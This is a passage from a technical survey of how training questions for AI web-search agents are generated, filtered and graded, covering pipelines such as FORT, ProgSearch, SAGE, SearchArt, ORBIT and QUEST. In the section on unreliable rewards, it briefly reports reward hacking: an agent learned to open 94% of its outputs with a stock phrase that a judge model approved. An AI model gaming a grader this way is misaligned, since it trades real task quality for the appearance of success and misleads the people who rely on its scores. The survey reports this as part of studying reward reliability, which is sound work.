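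The answer to one draft question is the director of a film about business schemes and a growing scam. The film's running time in minutes has three digits that add up to 10. In the year of its release, the Soviet Union shot down an aircraft that had set off from a place with four runways. The mentions of the Soviet Union and the four runways were enough to identify the incident and therefore the year, and the running time then left one film. The repaired draft refers only to "a certain country during the Cold War" and an international airport, and gives the sum of the digits only as a multiple of 5. The change to the digit clue doubles the number of possible running times between 100 and 199 minutes, from 10 to 20.

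Another draft described a murdered or threatened politician so vaguely that an unrelated person also fit the description. This time the repair added detail, specifying that "a certain European capital" was the capital of a federal republic in Central Europe.

Repair fixed 70% of the drafts that had shortcuts. The average number of searches needed to solve them rose from 28.7 to 55.6, and the answer first appeared in round 12.1 on average instead of round 5.4. The share in which the agent named the answer before finding the evidence fell only slightly, from 15.7% to 12.4%, presumably because vaguer clues don't remove information the model already has about the answer. Of the drafts that the agent had failed to solve, 40% became solvable after repair. These took 87.2 searches on average, and the agent named the answer before finding the evidence in only 1.7% of them. This second group is useful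 because a simpler pipeline would have discarded it as too hard, although a manual audit found that more than a quarter of its original drafts had no unique answer.

### Raising difficulty until an agent fails

ProgSearch used an agent in making questions before FORT did. *Synthesizing Agentic Data for Web Agents with Progressive Difficulty Enhancement Mechanisms* (Pandit, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2025) describes the method, which makes a question harder until a strong agent gets it wrong. The agent can search, open pages and run code, and it also finds the facts and writes the questions.

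In the first of ProgSearch's two methods, the agent builds a tree of facts from a starting entity. From Stanford, it might find that the university is in Palo Alto, then that Palo Alto is in the Bay Area. Each new fact must avoid the entities further up the branch so that the agent doesn't go in circles. The agent writes a question from the facts on one branch and then tries to solve it. If it succeeds, it adds the facts from another branch and writes a harder question. It stops when its answer disagrees with the reference answer.

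The second method keeps the answer fixed. The agent proposes several entities, and the software picks the one that people search for least. After each successful attempt, the solver explains which clues revealed the answer, and the question writer removes or blurs them. This is close to FORT's repair of shortcuts, except that it continues until the solver fails.

Stopping once an agent fails is a problem because an ambiguous question can also make an agent fail, and each round of blurring makes ambiguity more likely. Pandit and colleagues check separately for alternative answers, and only questions that an agent can solve end up in the training set. The pipeline produced about 12,000 questions, which an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-20b then attempted. Its correct answers yielded about 5,500 trajectories for supervised fine-tuning.

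To compare the questions fairly, the researchers had the same agent produce trajectories for two older synthetic datasets, TaskCraft and ASearcher, and trained the same models on each set. The ProgSearch trajectories averaged 20.4 tool calls, compared with 10.9 for ASearcher and 5.4 for TaskCraft. The results below are for Qwen3-8B, the stronger of the two models. FRAMES is a benchmark of multi-step questions written by people.

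| Training data | Trajectories | FRAMES | BrowseComp | Tool calls per FRAMES question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.6% | 1.2% | not reported |
| TaskCraft | 7,700 | 53.1% | 2.8% | 12.3 |
| ASearcher | 20,000 | 50.3% | 2.4% | 19.2 |
| ProgSearch | 5,500 | 61.1% | 5.2% | 12.7 |

The smallest dataset gave the best results, which is good evidence that the choice of questions matters. It's less clear that difficulty was the reason, because the datasets also differ in subject and in how strictly their makers checked them. The model trained on ASearcher searched far more than the other two but did worst of the three on FRAMES, so learning to search for longer evidently doesn't guarantee better results.

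Some of the questions that took the agent the most effort show why, as FORT argues, call counts can be a poor measure of difficulty. One asks for a covered commercial complex and gives its UNESCO listing date, its area to four decimal places, and its number on Iran's national heritage register, and says that it includes the Blue Mosque. The answer is the Tabriz Historic Bazaar Complex. A single search for those details would probably find it, but the agent made 80 tool calls. Another question asks for a foam manufacturer with its headquarters in Sherburn-in-Elmet, a small town in Yorkshire. The agent needed 93 calls to reach the reference answer, Zotefoams. Zotefoams has its headquarters in Croydon, in south London, so the false clue may account for some of those calls.

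### Aiming for a number of steps

*SAGE* (Xu, Han and colleagues, Findings of EACL, 2026) sets a target difficulty for each question instead of waiting for an agent to fail. The question-writing agent receives a random Wikipedia passage and a target of three to seven searches. It then explores a fixed copy of Wikipedia and writes a question that should take that many searches to answer.

A search agent then attempts the question four times. If any attempt matches the reference answer, the software compares the correct attempt that used the fewest searches with the target. If that attempt is too short, or all four are wrong, the question writer receives its own trajectory and the search agent's, and tries again. At the end, the software discards any question that no attempt solved.

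The shortest correct attempt is closer to the idea behind Q* than the average is, because a detour in one attempt can't make a question look hard if another attempt reached the answer quickly. Four attempts may still miss the shortest route, so the result is an estimate that a fifth attempt could lower.

One example question was meant to take four searches. The first draft asked when the publisher Muktodhara held the book sale that led to Bangladesh's Ekushey Book Fair. With both names in the question, the search agent needed fewer steps than planned. The new version asked about a national book fair whose pioneer had founded a publishing house in Kolkata during the Bangladesh Liberation War. It took four searches, and the answer was still February 21, 1972.

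First drafts were usually too easy or wrong, and only 18% had a confirmed answer and met the target. Three rounds of feedback raised this to 50%, but asking for a new question each time, without showing the writer what had gone wrong, raised it to 47%. Most of the gain therefore came from testing questions and replacing the failures. The trajectories added a little, mainly when the target was high.

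Xu and colleagues also had a model compare the two agents' trajectories and classify why drafts were too easy. In 35% of the easy drafts, one document contained several of the necessary facts. In 21%, a single search returned separate documents that the writer had expected the agent to find one at a time. Another 31% were too specific, and 13% only looked complicated. In the first two categories, which make up 56% of the easy drafts, several pieces of evidence turned up together. This supports FORT's account of shortcuts, using a different search tool and a much simpler kind of question.

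The researchers then trained two small models by reinforcement learning on 20,000 questions that had gone through up to two rounds of feedback. The larger, with seven billion parameters, scored 32.3% on FRAMES, compared with 26.2% after training on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and 25.0% after training on MuSiQue, an older set of questions with two to four steps. When the researchers replaced the Wikipedia search tool with Google, the model scored 2.6% on BrowseComp, half a point higher than after training on the best of the older datasets, or about one more question in a sample of 200.

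A third round of feedback made the questions harder, but the model trained on them did worse. Its FRAMES score fell from 32.3% to 28.1%, a difference of about 13 questions out of 300, which could be partly chance. Its score on the researchers' own test questions, a larger sample, also fell, from 38.1% to 34.1%. Xu and colleagues conclude that questions have to be learnable as well as difficult, which agrees with the arithmetic of group attempts.

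### A dispersion score that runs backwards

Running an agent on every draft is expensive, so it would help to know beforehand which facts are likely to make a hard question. *SearchArt* (2026), a July report from Huawei Cloud, ranks small graphs of facts before a model writes any questions from them. The ranking combines structural complexity (how many links each entity has, and how deep and wide the graph is) with a measure of how widely the evidence is scattered. The second measure targets FORT's first shortcut, in which one page covers several clues.

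The software records which search and which document supplied each fact, groups the facts by source, and counts them. If n is the list of counts, the printed formula for Evidence Source Dispersion is

ESD = σ(n) / μ(n)

where σ is the standard deviation and μ is the mean. According to the report, a higher score means that the evidence is more dispersed, and the software keeps the graphs that rank highest overall. But this ratio, known as the coefficient of variation, measures how unequal the counts are. Here it is for eight facts from different numbers of sources, beside the simpler measure that FORT uses, the number of distinct sources divided by the number of clues (here, facts):

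| Facts from each source | Mean | Standard deviation | ESD | Sources ÷ facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 3, 2, 2, 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 50% |
| 5, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1.73 | 0.87 | 50% |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 12.5% |

The score is zero when eight facts are on eight separate pages, which is as scattered as the evidence can be. It rises to 0.87 when five facts are on one page and three other pages have one each, so a high value indicates concentration. The last row shows a more serious problem, because a graph whose facts all come from one page scores zero, the same as the ideal case. FORT's measure distinguishes the best case from the worst, but it can't distinguish an even split among four sources from a lopsided one.

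If the software uses the formula as printed and ranks high values first, this part of the ranking favors graphs in which one page supplies most of the facts. The mistake may exist only in the report, since the code could invert the score or rank low values first. The finished agent scored 70.06% on BrowseComp, but that result doesn't show whether the code contains the mistake, because the ranking score is one small part of a long pipeline.

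*SearchArt* also uses the results of real searches. Strong agents attempt the finished questions several times, and the team treats those that remain difficult as hard examples. The team then shows the agents' long trajectories on these questions to the model that writes the next batch. A question whose facts are all on one page is unlikely to count as hard by this test, whatever its dispersion score.

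## How questions are filtered, and what the filters discard

Models that write questions make mistakes, such as inventing links between facts, giving wrong dates, and describing people so vaguely that the description also fits somebody else. Researchers therefore test draft questions before training agents on them. Even teams that disagree about what makes a good question use much the same tests. *SearchArt* sets them out as five checks in a fixed order.

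### From text cleaning to trajectory selection

Text cleaning comes first. Rules and a language model remove questions that are in unsupported languages, mix languages inappropriately, or contain more than two interrogative sentences. They also remove refusals, very long answers (the limit might be 1,000 tokens), and questions that reveal how they were written. For example, a question containing the words "in the knowledge graph" depends on a graph that the agent will never see.

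The second check is a closed-book test, which catches questions a model can answer from memory. A baseline model answers each question several times without searching, and if any attempt succeeds, the team removes the question or gives it lower priority. Such tests can be strict enough to count a lucky guess as knowledge. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), a benchmark on when agents should ask the user for clarification, uses a prompt that tells the model to give its best guess and not to say it needs to search.

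The model can fail to match a reference answer from memory because that answer is wrong, so its failure doesn't show that the question is sound. In the third check, the same model attempts the question several times with search tools. If an attempt matches the reference answer, the answer is probably on the web and fits the question. The team prioritizes questions that the model solves in at most half of its attempts, including those it never solves.

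A stronger agent then attempts each of these questions several times. If at least one attempt matches its answer, the team keeps the question and saves the successful trajectories for training. If none match, the team discards the question, because it can't tell whether the question is too hard, has a wrong or non-unique answer, or lacks evidence.

A judge model then selects among the successful trajectories based on how efficient, well sourced and different from one another they are. Before supervised fine-tuning, the team also drops trajectories with fewer than 3 or more than 100 turns, with more than 20% failed tool calls, or with repetitive reasoning.

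A correct answer is only weak evidence of good sourcing. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) audited 256 trajectories that had all passed an answer check. In 112 of them (43.8%), the sourcing was poor, usually because the cited sources weren't independent of one another.

### What repeated attempts get wrong

The closed-book test and the strong agent's test both depend on a few attempts, so chance plays a large part. Suppose a model can answer a question from memory 20% of the time. It has a 0.8⁴, or about 41%, chance of failing four times in a row, in which case the question passes as one that requires search. Now suppose the strong agent can solve a valid question 10% of the time. It has a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance of failing four times in a row, in which case the team discards the question.

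| Attempts | Memorized question (20% per attempt) gets through | Valid hard question (10% per attempt) is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% |
| 4 | 41% | 66% |
| 8 | 17% | 43% |
| 16 | 3% | 19% |

More attempts reduce both errors. Closed-book attempts take little compute, but each attempt by the strong agent is a full search, so the second error takes more compute to reduce. These figures assume that attempts are independent. Extra attempts help less if an agent keeps making the same mistake.

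A larger invented example shows what happens to a whole set. Suppose 1,000 questions reach the strong agent, which attempts each one four times.

| Type of question | Number | Chance that an attempt matches the reference | Kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, fairly hard | 400 | 50% | 375 | 25 |
| Valid, very hard | 400 | 10% | 138 | 262 |
| Two answers fit equally well | 100 | 40% | 87 | 13 |
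| Wrong reference answer | 100 | 0% | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 600 | 400 |

The check removes all the questions with wrong answers, but 287 of the 400 questions it discards are valid. The share of very hard questions among the valid ones falls from half to about a quarter. Of the 100 questions with two answers, 87 pass, because the agent has to give the reference answer only once. Real agents will sometimes match a wrong reference answer too, as one did when it accepted Leipzig as the answer to the puzzle about a divided city.

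Solving a question is therefore weak evidence that its answer is unique. In *TRACE* (2026), a separate model receives the question and its source documents and has to derive the answer without seeing the proposed one. This is a better test of whether the answer follows from the sources, but the model can't find another valid answer in documents it isn't given. *Glasseek* (2026) uses one check to look for another person or thing that fits the question, and a second to test whether an agent can find the intended answer.

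### ORBIT's low-cost verification

Thakur and colleagues verified their questions without paying for search tools or model access. A script running on a 2018 laptop entered prompts into DeepSeek's free chat website, where the model could search the web. Generating 44,100 question-answer pairs took two to three months.

The same model then checked each question-answer pair it had produced by searching up to 50 documents and reporting whether the answer met every clue. A small model, Qwen3-4B, read these reports and removed pairs whose answers lacked sufficient support. This left about 27,100 pairs, or 61.5%.

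Models tend to favor their own output, so the team used other models for the second check. Software collected the text of the web pages cited in the first check, and Qwen3-4B answered the question from that text. If its answer didn't match the reference, a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, tried too. A match from either was enough, and 19,790 pairs passed. As the paper describes it, however, the prompt also contained the proposed answer, so agreement is weaker evidence than it would be in *TRACE*. Neither check looks for other answers that might fit, and no stage is a closed-book test.

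The researchers also rechecked 400 to 500 of the rejected pairs with ChatGPT's help and restored 210, about half. They don't explain how they chose which pairs to recheck. If the rechecked pairs were typical of the 7,300 that failed the second check, that check discarded more than 3,000 usable questions.

ORBIT kept about 45% of its drafts overall. *QUEST* (2026), which also has to check its marking schemes, kept only 35% of 17,000 tasks with objective answers.

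### What people find when they check by hand

The most detailed manual check of puzzle questions is in *FORT-Searcher*. Three annotators with graduate research training examined 150 finished questions: 50 that the pipeline had accepted immediately, 50 that it had repaired because they were too easy, and 50 that it had repaired because its agent couldn't solve them. They also examined the original drafts of the repaired questions. They didn't know which group or version they were reading.

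| Questions | Correct answer | Supported by sources | Unique answer | Unambiguous wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted immediately | 96% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| Too easy, before repair | 98% | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| Too easy, after repair | 94% | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| Unsolved, before repair | 88% | 86% | 72% | 74% |
| Unsolved, after repair | 94% | 92% | 90% | 88% |

Each row has 50 questions, so one question is worth two percentage points and small differences mean little. Still, the easy drafts became slightly worse on every measure after repair, as expected when software makes clues vaguer.

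SearchArt's simpler rule would have discarded all 50 of the unsolved drafts that annotators checked, yet 44 had a correct answer and 36 had a unique one. These proportions are probably lower among all unsolved drafts, because the annotators saw only drafts that the software later repaired, and it failed to repair 60% of unsolved drafts.

The share of questions judged to have a unique answer also depends on how much proof annotators demand. For *LoHoSearch* (2026), a benchmark of 544 automatically generated puzzles, annotators confirmed that 70.8% had a unique answer. For the other 29.2%, they searched thoroughly and found no alternative but couldn't rule one out.

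People make similar mistakes when they write the questions themselves. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) describes a BrowseComp question about a book whose author later returned to acting, but the author and the actor were two people with the same name. Chen and colleagues found another question whose reference answer is the Indian actor Rishi Kapoor, although the American actor Matthew Modine also fits. *FineVerify* (2026) reports ten confirmed errors in a sample of 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus. Reviewers examined only the questions a model had flagged, so the true error rate may be higher than 5%.

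*SearchGym* (2026) includes an outside audit of the questions used to train Search-R1, an earlier search agent. The questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The audit found problems in 20.64% of them: 12.75% had answers that change over time, 4.71% were unclear, 2.82% had factual errors and 0.36% mixed languages. For example, the reference answer for the name of the monkey in *The Lion King* is "Kwaheri" instead of Rafiki.

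That total needs some caution, because the auditor was a language model and the paper promotes a rival source of training questions. Some of the supposed defects are also just how people type. The audit rejects "when does 13 reasons why season 2 episode 1?" because it lacks a verb, but most readers would understand it as asking for the air date, and the reference answer gives one.

*Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) looked for narrower problems in 169,615 training questions. It found yes/no answers in 3.23% and formatting faults in 0.97%. Retraining without the yes/no questions raised accuracy by only about 0.7 points, in a single run.

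### Errors by the judges

The judge models behind most of these checks also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of automatic graders. On one set of mathematics problems, a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Not all judges lean towards acceptance, but *SLMJury* (2026) also found this tendency among small judges. When the best three made errors, 60% to 65% of the time they had accepted a wrong answer.

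Judges probably do better with the short names and dates in search puzzles, but even a low error rate adds up over several attempts. A judge that wrongly accepts 5% of wrong answers has about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of accepting at least one of four wrong answers. That mistake would cause the closed-book test to discard a good question, or the strong agent's test to keep a bad one. Adding a second judge may not help much, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In one study from the survey, nine leading models together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

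Graders can also wrongly reject correct answers mainly on hard problems. One grader in the survey, which had no reference answers, rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A judge with a reference answer should do better, but if it has any such tendency, the filter would discard more hard questions than it already does by chance.

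### How the filters change the mix of questions

Some of the narrowing is deliberate. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean benchmark, requires every question to have one answer that doesn't change over time. *DeepSearchQA* (2026) began with questions meant to reflect realistic requests, then kept only objective ones with definitive answers. Each of its 900 questions also specifies a date or refers to fixed data, such as the 2020 census. Both are benchmarks, but training pipelines have similar rules. *SearchArt* took questions from real users and removed trivial ones and highly subjective ones without verifiable evidence.

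ORBIT's published figures show roughly how filters change the mix of subjects. Each subject started with about 2,940 draft questions. About 2,000 (roughly 68%) survived in science and technology, the largest subject in the final set, and about 500 (roughly 17%) in puzzles, the smallest. Verification alone therefore produced a four-to-one ratio between subjects that started equal.

A closed-book test also favors obscure subjects, although these studies don't measure this effect. Suppose half the draft questions are about famous subjects, which the model answers correctly from memory 60% of the time, and half are about obscure subjects, which it answers correctly 5% of the time. If the test discards every question the model gets right at least once in four attempts, 2.6% of the famous questions and 81% of the obscure ones survive, so obscure subjects make up 97% of what remains.

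The same test also tends to remove questions with few possible answers. A model guessing at random on a yes/no question has a 94% chance of being right at least once in four attempts. Someone who asks whether a medicine is safe to take with grapefruit has good reason to want an answer backed by sources, but a strict closed-book test would usually remove the question. Text cleaning removes questions whose reference answer is that nobody knows, so an agent trained on the rest gets no practice in searching properly and then reporting that it found nothing.

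Filters for difficulty also go out of date as models improve. *FORT-Searcher* reports that a model from early 2026 solved 97.5% of a sample from InfoSeek and 94.0% of a sample from DeepDive, both training sets from 2025. SearchArt's preference for questions that an agent solves at most half the time would now exclude nearly all of these questions.

Removing easy questions can also make training worse, at least for small models. Thakur and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter agent on equal parts of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and ORBIT, and it averaged 46.0% across eight benchmarks. When they changed the proportions to 1:2:4, so that ORBIT made up more than half, the average fell to 43.3%. They conclude that small agents need simple questions as a step towards harder ones. But all eight benchmarks use Wikipedia, and some come from the same collections as the easy questions, which favors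 the first mixture.

### The defense: unreliable rewards

Teams discard changeable, ambiguous and subjective questions because they can't grade the answers reliably. *SearchGym* gives the example of a question about the rank of India's economy, where the reference answer is "seventh" but the audit gives the current rank as fourth. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts, finds the current rank in six and relies on an old page in two. By the usual formula, the two outdated answers each get an advantage of +1.73 and the six current ones get −0.58, so the agent learns to trust old pages.

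Ambiguous questions penalize good answers in the same way, and subjective ones have no reference answer at all.

How much damage this does depends on the kind of error. Gupta and Joshi explain that random mistakes weaken the learning signal by a factor of

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected)

For the judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, J is about 0.5. If its errors were random, the agent would still learn in the right direction, but about half as fast. A mistake that the agent can learn to trigger is far more dangerous. In one experiment, a judge approved answers that opened with certain stock phrases, and soon 94% of the agent's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". An outdated reference answer falls between these two cases. It misleads the agent every time that question comes up, but the agent can't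 exploit it on other questions. According to the survey, such errors either gradually reduce accuracy or do limited damage.

Experiments with wrong reference answers disagree about how much noise is tolerable. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found measurable losses in mathematics when 20% to 30% of the answers were wrong, and found no safe level. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that performance stayed close to normal in most of its settings with up to 30% of the answers wrong. Neither result is about search. But well under 30% of FORT's finished questions have defects, so stricter filtering would probably improve reward quality only slightly, while each extra rule removes more kinds of question.

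Questions can be repaired instead of removed, and both FORT and *Glasseek* do this to adjust difficulty. Repair also works for questions whose answers change. For example, a trainer can add "in 2017" to the question about India's economy and then grade it reliably. But the repaired question is less useful as an example of what people want to know, since most people who ask about an economy's rank want its current rank.

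## The case for tasks closer to what people ask

People ask search agents which laptop to buy, what a new tax rule means for them, or how an unfamiliar field has developed. These questions rarely have a short answer, so puzzle sets leave them out. Some researchers who find puzzles too narrow still have models write every question, but include questions that call for lists, comparisons and long reports as well as single facts. Others start with questions that people typed, and either train agents on them directly or have a model imitate them.

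Most of these tasks have no single correct answer, so trainers grade attempts with a rubric, a list or tree of criteria that a good answer should meet.

### Writing the marking scheme first

In *QUEST* (May 2026), researchers at Ohio State University and Amazon argue that single-answer questions teach an agent to find facts but not to combine many sources in a longer answer. They add that these questions give the agent a single right-or-wrong reward, which doesn't show which parts of a long answer were good.

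The team's software starts with keywords from Google Trends, which tracks Google searches. A model adds ten related keywords, searches the web and reads pages. From these it extracts constraints, or conditions that a grader can check, and arranges them in a rubric tree. It then writes the question, which has to state nearly all the constraints. A second model turns the tree into a Python script that scores answers. Puzzle writers instead start from an answer and hide it behind clues.

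Each node in the tree has settings that determine how a mistake affects the total:

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| Critical | If this node fails, its parent fails too |
| Non-critical | If this node fails, the parent loses only part of its score |
| Sequential | After one child fails, all later children fail |
| Parallel | Each child counts separately |

One task asks the agent to identify the two major fatal listeria outbreaks in the United States in 2024, name the company involved in each, give the number of deaths, and say which outbreak was deadlier. The script checks the comparison only after it has confirmed both outbreaks. Every node is critical, so one wrong figure makes the whole score zero.

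Another task, writing a reference guide to three sets of rules from the US communications regulator, penalizes a single error less. The rules cover backup power, deadlines for reporting outages, and notices to emergency call centers. The tree has ten checks under three non-critical branches. Each branch's score is the average of its checks, so one wrong deadline lowers only part of one branch's score. If that branch has four checks, an otherwise correct answer would score 3/4 on the branch and, if the three branches count equally, 11/12 overall.

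Partial credit is useful in reinforcement learning because eight imperfect guides can have different scores, so the agent can still learn from them. The team therefore reserved for reinforcement learning the 864 objective tasks (those with checkable answers) that its teacher model never completed. A pipeline that only compares short answers would normally discard questions that its strongest agent never solved.

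A rubric can also accept more than one answer. Under the prompt's rules, the model can't require Madison Square Garden, for instance, when several New York arenas would meet the conditions. An agent that finds a different arena can get full marks, whereas on a puzzle with two valid answers it would lose marks for giving the one missing from the answer key.

### Whether the rubrics reward the right things

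Since models write the rubric, the question and the scoring script, a mistake in one can pass into the others. Four graduate students examined 50 of the scripts. Two scripts didn't run properly, and six contained errors such as requirements that weren't in the question. Some scripts checked only the content of an answer, not whether it was true.

A later audit of the fine-tuning data gave better results. Annotators approved the rubric in 99 of 100 objective tasks and the script in 97. They also compared 110 of the scripts' judgments with their own, and 108 matched. In the other two, the script had accepted a wrong answer.

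That audit covered only tasks for which the teacher had produced an acceptable answer. The 864 tasks reserved for reinforcement learning probably contain more faults, because a bad rubric is one reason a teacher might fail every time. The annotators could check that a rubric was relevant and matched its question, but not that it covered what the person asking cared about, because no real person had asked the question.

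### Scoring one report against another

For open-ended tasks, the agent writes a report, and the rubric always has four main criteria: instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight. A model adds more specific criteria under each and assigns weights. For example, insight has the largest weight (0.34) for a question about whether Apple's rumored folding phone could succeed, while comprehensiveness has the largest for a request for a beginner's guide to an investment index.

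The team first had a judge mark each criterion as unmet, partly met or fully met, but about half the reports got nearly full marks. The team then had the judge rate each report as a win, tie or loss against one by a stronger model, and the agent lost almost every time. Both methods gave too many attempts the same score.

The final version shows the judge both reports and has it give each one a mark from 0 to 10 on every criterion. If J is a report's weighted total, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, then

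score = J(candidate) / (J(candidate) + J(reference))

Here is an invented case using the weights from the folding-phone question. (The weight for readability is what remains after the other three.)

| Criterion | Weight | Candidate | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insight | 0.34 | 6 | 8 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 7 | 8 |
| Instruction following | 0.24 | 8 | 8 |
| Readability | 0.12 | 8 | 7 |
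| J | | 0.702 | 0.788 |

The score is 0.702 / (0.702 + 0.788), or 0.471. A score of 0.5 would mean that the reports were equally good. Since most scores fall in a narrow range around that point, the team converts them into five reward levels:

| Score | Candidate's J as a share of the reference's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 100% or more | 1 |
| 0.475 to 0.5 | 90% to 100% | 0.75 |
| 0.45 to 0.475 | 82% to 90% | 0.5 |
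| 0.425 to 0.45 | 74% to 82% | 0.25 |
| Below 0.425 | Below 74% | 0 |

The candidate in the example gets a reward of 0.5. If the judge had given it 7 for insight instead of 6, its score would have risen only to 0.483, but its reward would have risen to 0.75. Small differences in judgment can therefore change the reward a lot. The team had two judge models rank the same three reports on each of 45 tasks, and the models' rankings were identical on 28 tasks (62%). That is far better than the one in six expected by chance. The disagreements were mostly over reports with similar scores, but those reports are the most likely to be near the boundary between two reward levels.

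The last step takes account of citations:

final reward = rubric reward × (0.75 + 0.25 × share of citations supported)

The rubric reward multiplies everything else, so a bad report scores low even if its citations are good. But a report with no supported citations loses only a quarter of its reward, which is a small penalty for an agent whose main job is to find evidence.

### Trending topics are not requests

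Google Trends can show that many people are searching for a folding iPhone, but not whether they want the price, the release date or a picture, so the model has to invent the request. Its question about the phone reads like an assignment for a business course. It is more than 150 words long, has four numbered parts, and quotes the percentage of buyers who worry about durability.

The prompt calls for "authentic and practical user needs", but some of its other rules make this difficult. Each task must require sustained effort, and the model must avoid non-English websites, fast-changing answers, and vague words such as "good" and "better", even in open-ended questions. People who search for a trending topic often want the latest news, so the ban on fast-changing answers excludes much of what made the topic popular. The ban on vague words excludes "Which is better?", one of the most natural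 questions about two products.

Trending topics probably make the subjects more current and varied than rare Wikidata entities. But a list of trends favors topics with a sudden rise in interest, so it may include this week's celebrity scandal but not back pain.

### Questions inferred from published surveys

*SearchArt* starts with reports that people have written. It treats a published survey as the answer to a question and has a model work out the question.

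For English, the software searches an archive of scientific preprints for papers since 2020 with words such as "survey" or "review" in the title, favoring peer-reviewed or widely cited ones. For Chinese, it collects reports from public sources, and a model removes those that are shallow, promotional or poorly supported. A model then reads each document and writes an open-ended request that the document would answer well. A survey of retrieval-augmented generation, in which models answer from retrieved documents, might become a request to analyze the field's main methods, benchmarks, limitations and future directions.

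The survey's publication date limits what the answer should cover, since a 2023 survey would otherwise be a poor reference for a question asked in 2026. The request also can't contain the survey's title, authors or other identifying details. But the survey is still on the web, so an agent that searches for the topic and the word "survey" may find it and paraphrase it.

The advantage of this method is that the reference answers come from people, often experts, who have already decided what matters in the subject. But another good report might cover different points. The choice of sources also skews the questions toward technology. Artificial intelligence and data account for 40% of them and information and communication technology for another 14%, compared with 7% for market and policy research. This reasonably reflects what researchers write surveys about, but few members of the public need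 a literature review.

The same team also varies its puzzle questions by asking the model to write some that are conversational and some that need a paragraph in reply, because an agent trained only on dense lists of clues might learn to handle nothing else.

### Criteria taken from a search

*Sage-A1.5* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2026), an October report on a general-purpose agent, similarly argues that agents can answer most questions in existing datasets by finding one or a few key facts, so they get little practice in exploring a subject broadly.

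The laboratory gives a question-writing agent a topic and a keyword. The agent searches, reads pages and follows leads, and the software uses the agent's trajectory to construct an open-ended question and the criteria for marking answers. A criterion might require a particular fact, a comparison or a conclusion. A second agent researches the question and writes a report. An evaluator checks the report against the criteria and its claims against the evidence the agent found. Only reports above a set score go into supervised fine-tuning.

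This ties the criteria to evidence an agent has actually found, and the evaluator doesn't need a reference report. Scores given without one could be inflated in the way the *QUEST* team observed, although a judge can probably tell whether a report mentions a specific fact more reliably than whether it is insightful. A more basic limitation is that the criteria depend on one search. If the first agent missed the best source, a later agent that finds it may get no credit.

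The laboratory still builds puzzles in which several chains of clues lead to the same answer, and uses them to train an agent to divide a search among several helpers. *Sage-A1.5* treats puzzles and research questions as practice for different skills.

### Starting with questions from users

Letting people ask their own questions shows more directly what they want. The *SearchArt* team put a search agent online, invited people to use it for everyday questions, and collected their ratings of the answers.

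The report's main example of a realistic question comes from someone who uses two 27-inch 4K monitors for programming, spreadsheets and occasional games, and is thinking of replacing them with one 32-inch 4K monitor. The answer should consider models released or expected around May 2026, what owners say about those models, value for money and the space available. An agent has to find current products and prices, compare them, and relate the results to this person's desk and habits. No web page contains the answer, and two sensible advisers might disagree.

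The team trained on a filtered set of the questions people asked. Annotators kept only questions whose answers had satisfied the user, and removed those that one or two simple searches could answer. A user's satisfaction is some evidence that the question was clear and the answer useful, although a fluent but wrong answer can also satisfy people.

Screening by satisfaction also underrepresents the questions that the existing agent handles worst. In an invented example, 200 questions remain after the ones that are too easy are removed. Of these, 150 are fairly hard, and the agent satisfies users on 80% of them. The other 50 are very hard, and it satisfies users on 30%. The screen therefore keeps 120 fairly hard questions and 15 very hard ones, which reduces the very hard share from 25% to 11%.

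The remaining questions were too few and covered too few subjects to train on alone. The team therefore gave them as examples to the model that writes its puzzle questions and asked it for new questions with the same style and practical purpose, but as difficult as the puzzles. Annotators removed new questions that seemed contrived. A strong model then attempted the rest, and the team discarded those that needed little searching or that the model answered inconsistently across repeated attempts.

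The consistency check is a sensible way to catch badly defined questions, but it can also reject questions like the one about monitors. If the two options are nearly equal for this user, one attempt may argue well for keeping both screens and another for replacing them. People also have the most reason to ask for help when a decision is close.

The finished set contains model-written questions in the style of selected users, most of them harder than what people usually ask. An agent trained on it can learn to handle preferences and loosely stated needs. The team deliberately changed the proportions, so the set can't be used to estimate how often people have such needs.

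### Training on logged queries

Search-engine logs avoid some of these problems, because the people who typed the queries were not trying out a research agent. Yamada, Ikeda and colleagues (2025), in *An Open and Reproducible Deep Research Agent for Long-Form Question Answering*, trained an agent largely on such logs. Of their 1,000 questions, 500 came from Researchy Questions, a collection of commercial search-engine queries that call for more than a simple fact. Another 200 came from Natural Questions, and the other 300 came from the organizers of a competition the team entered.

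The untrained agent answered each question 20 times. OpenAI's o3-mini scored every answer for clarity and insight. For Researchy Questions, it also scored factuality by checking whether the answer agreed with key points from the pages people clicked after typing the query. The team paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question and trained the agent on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.

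On 100 other queries from Researchy Questions, the average score for clarity rose from 6.71 to 8.18 and the score for insight from 6.52 to 7.50. The researchers graded this test in the same way as the training answers, so some of that improvement may only mean that the agent learned to write answers that the judge scores highly. The factuality score, which depends on outside evidence, rose only from 43.4 to 44.3.

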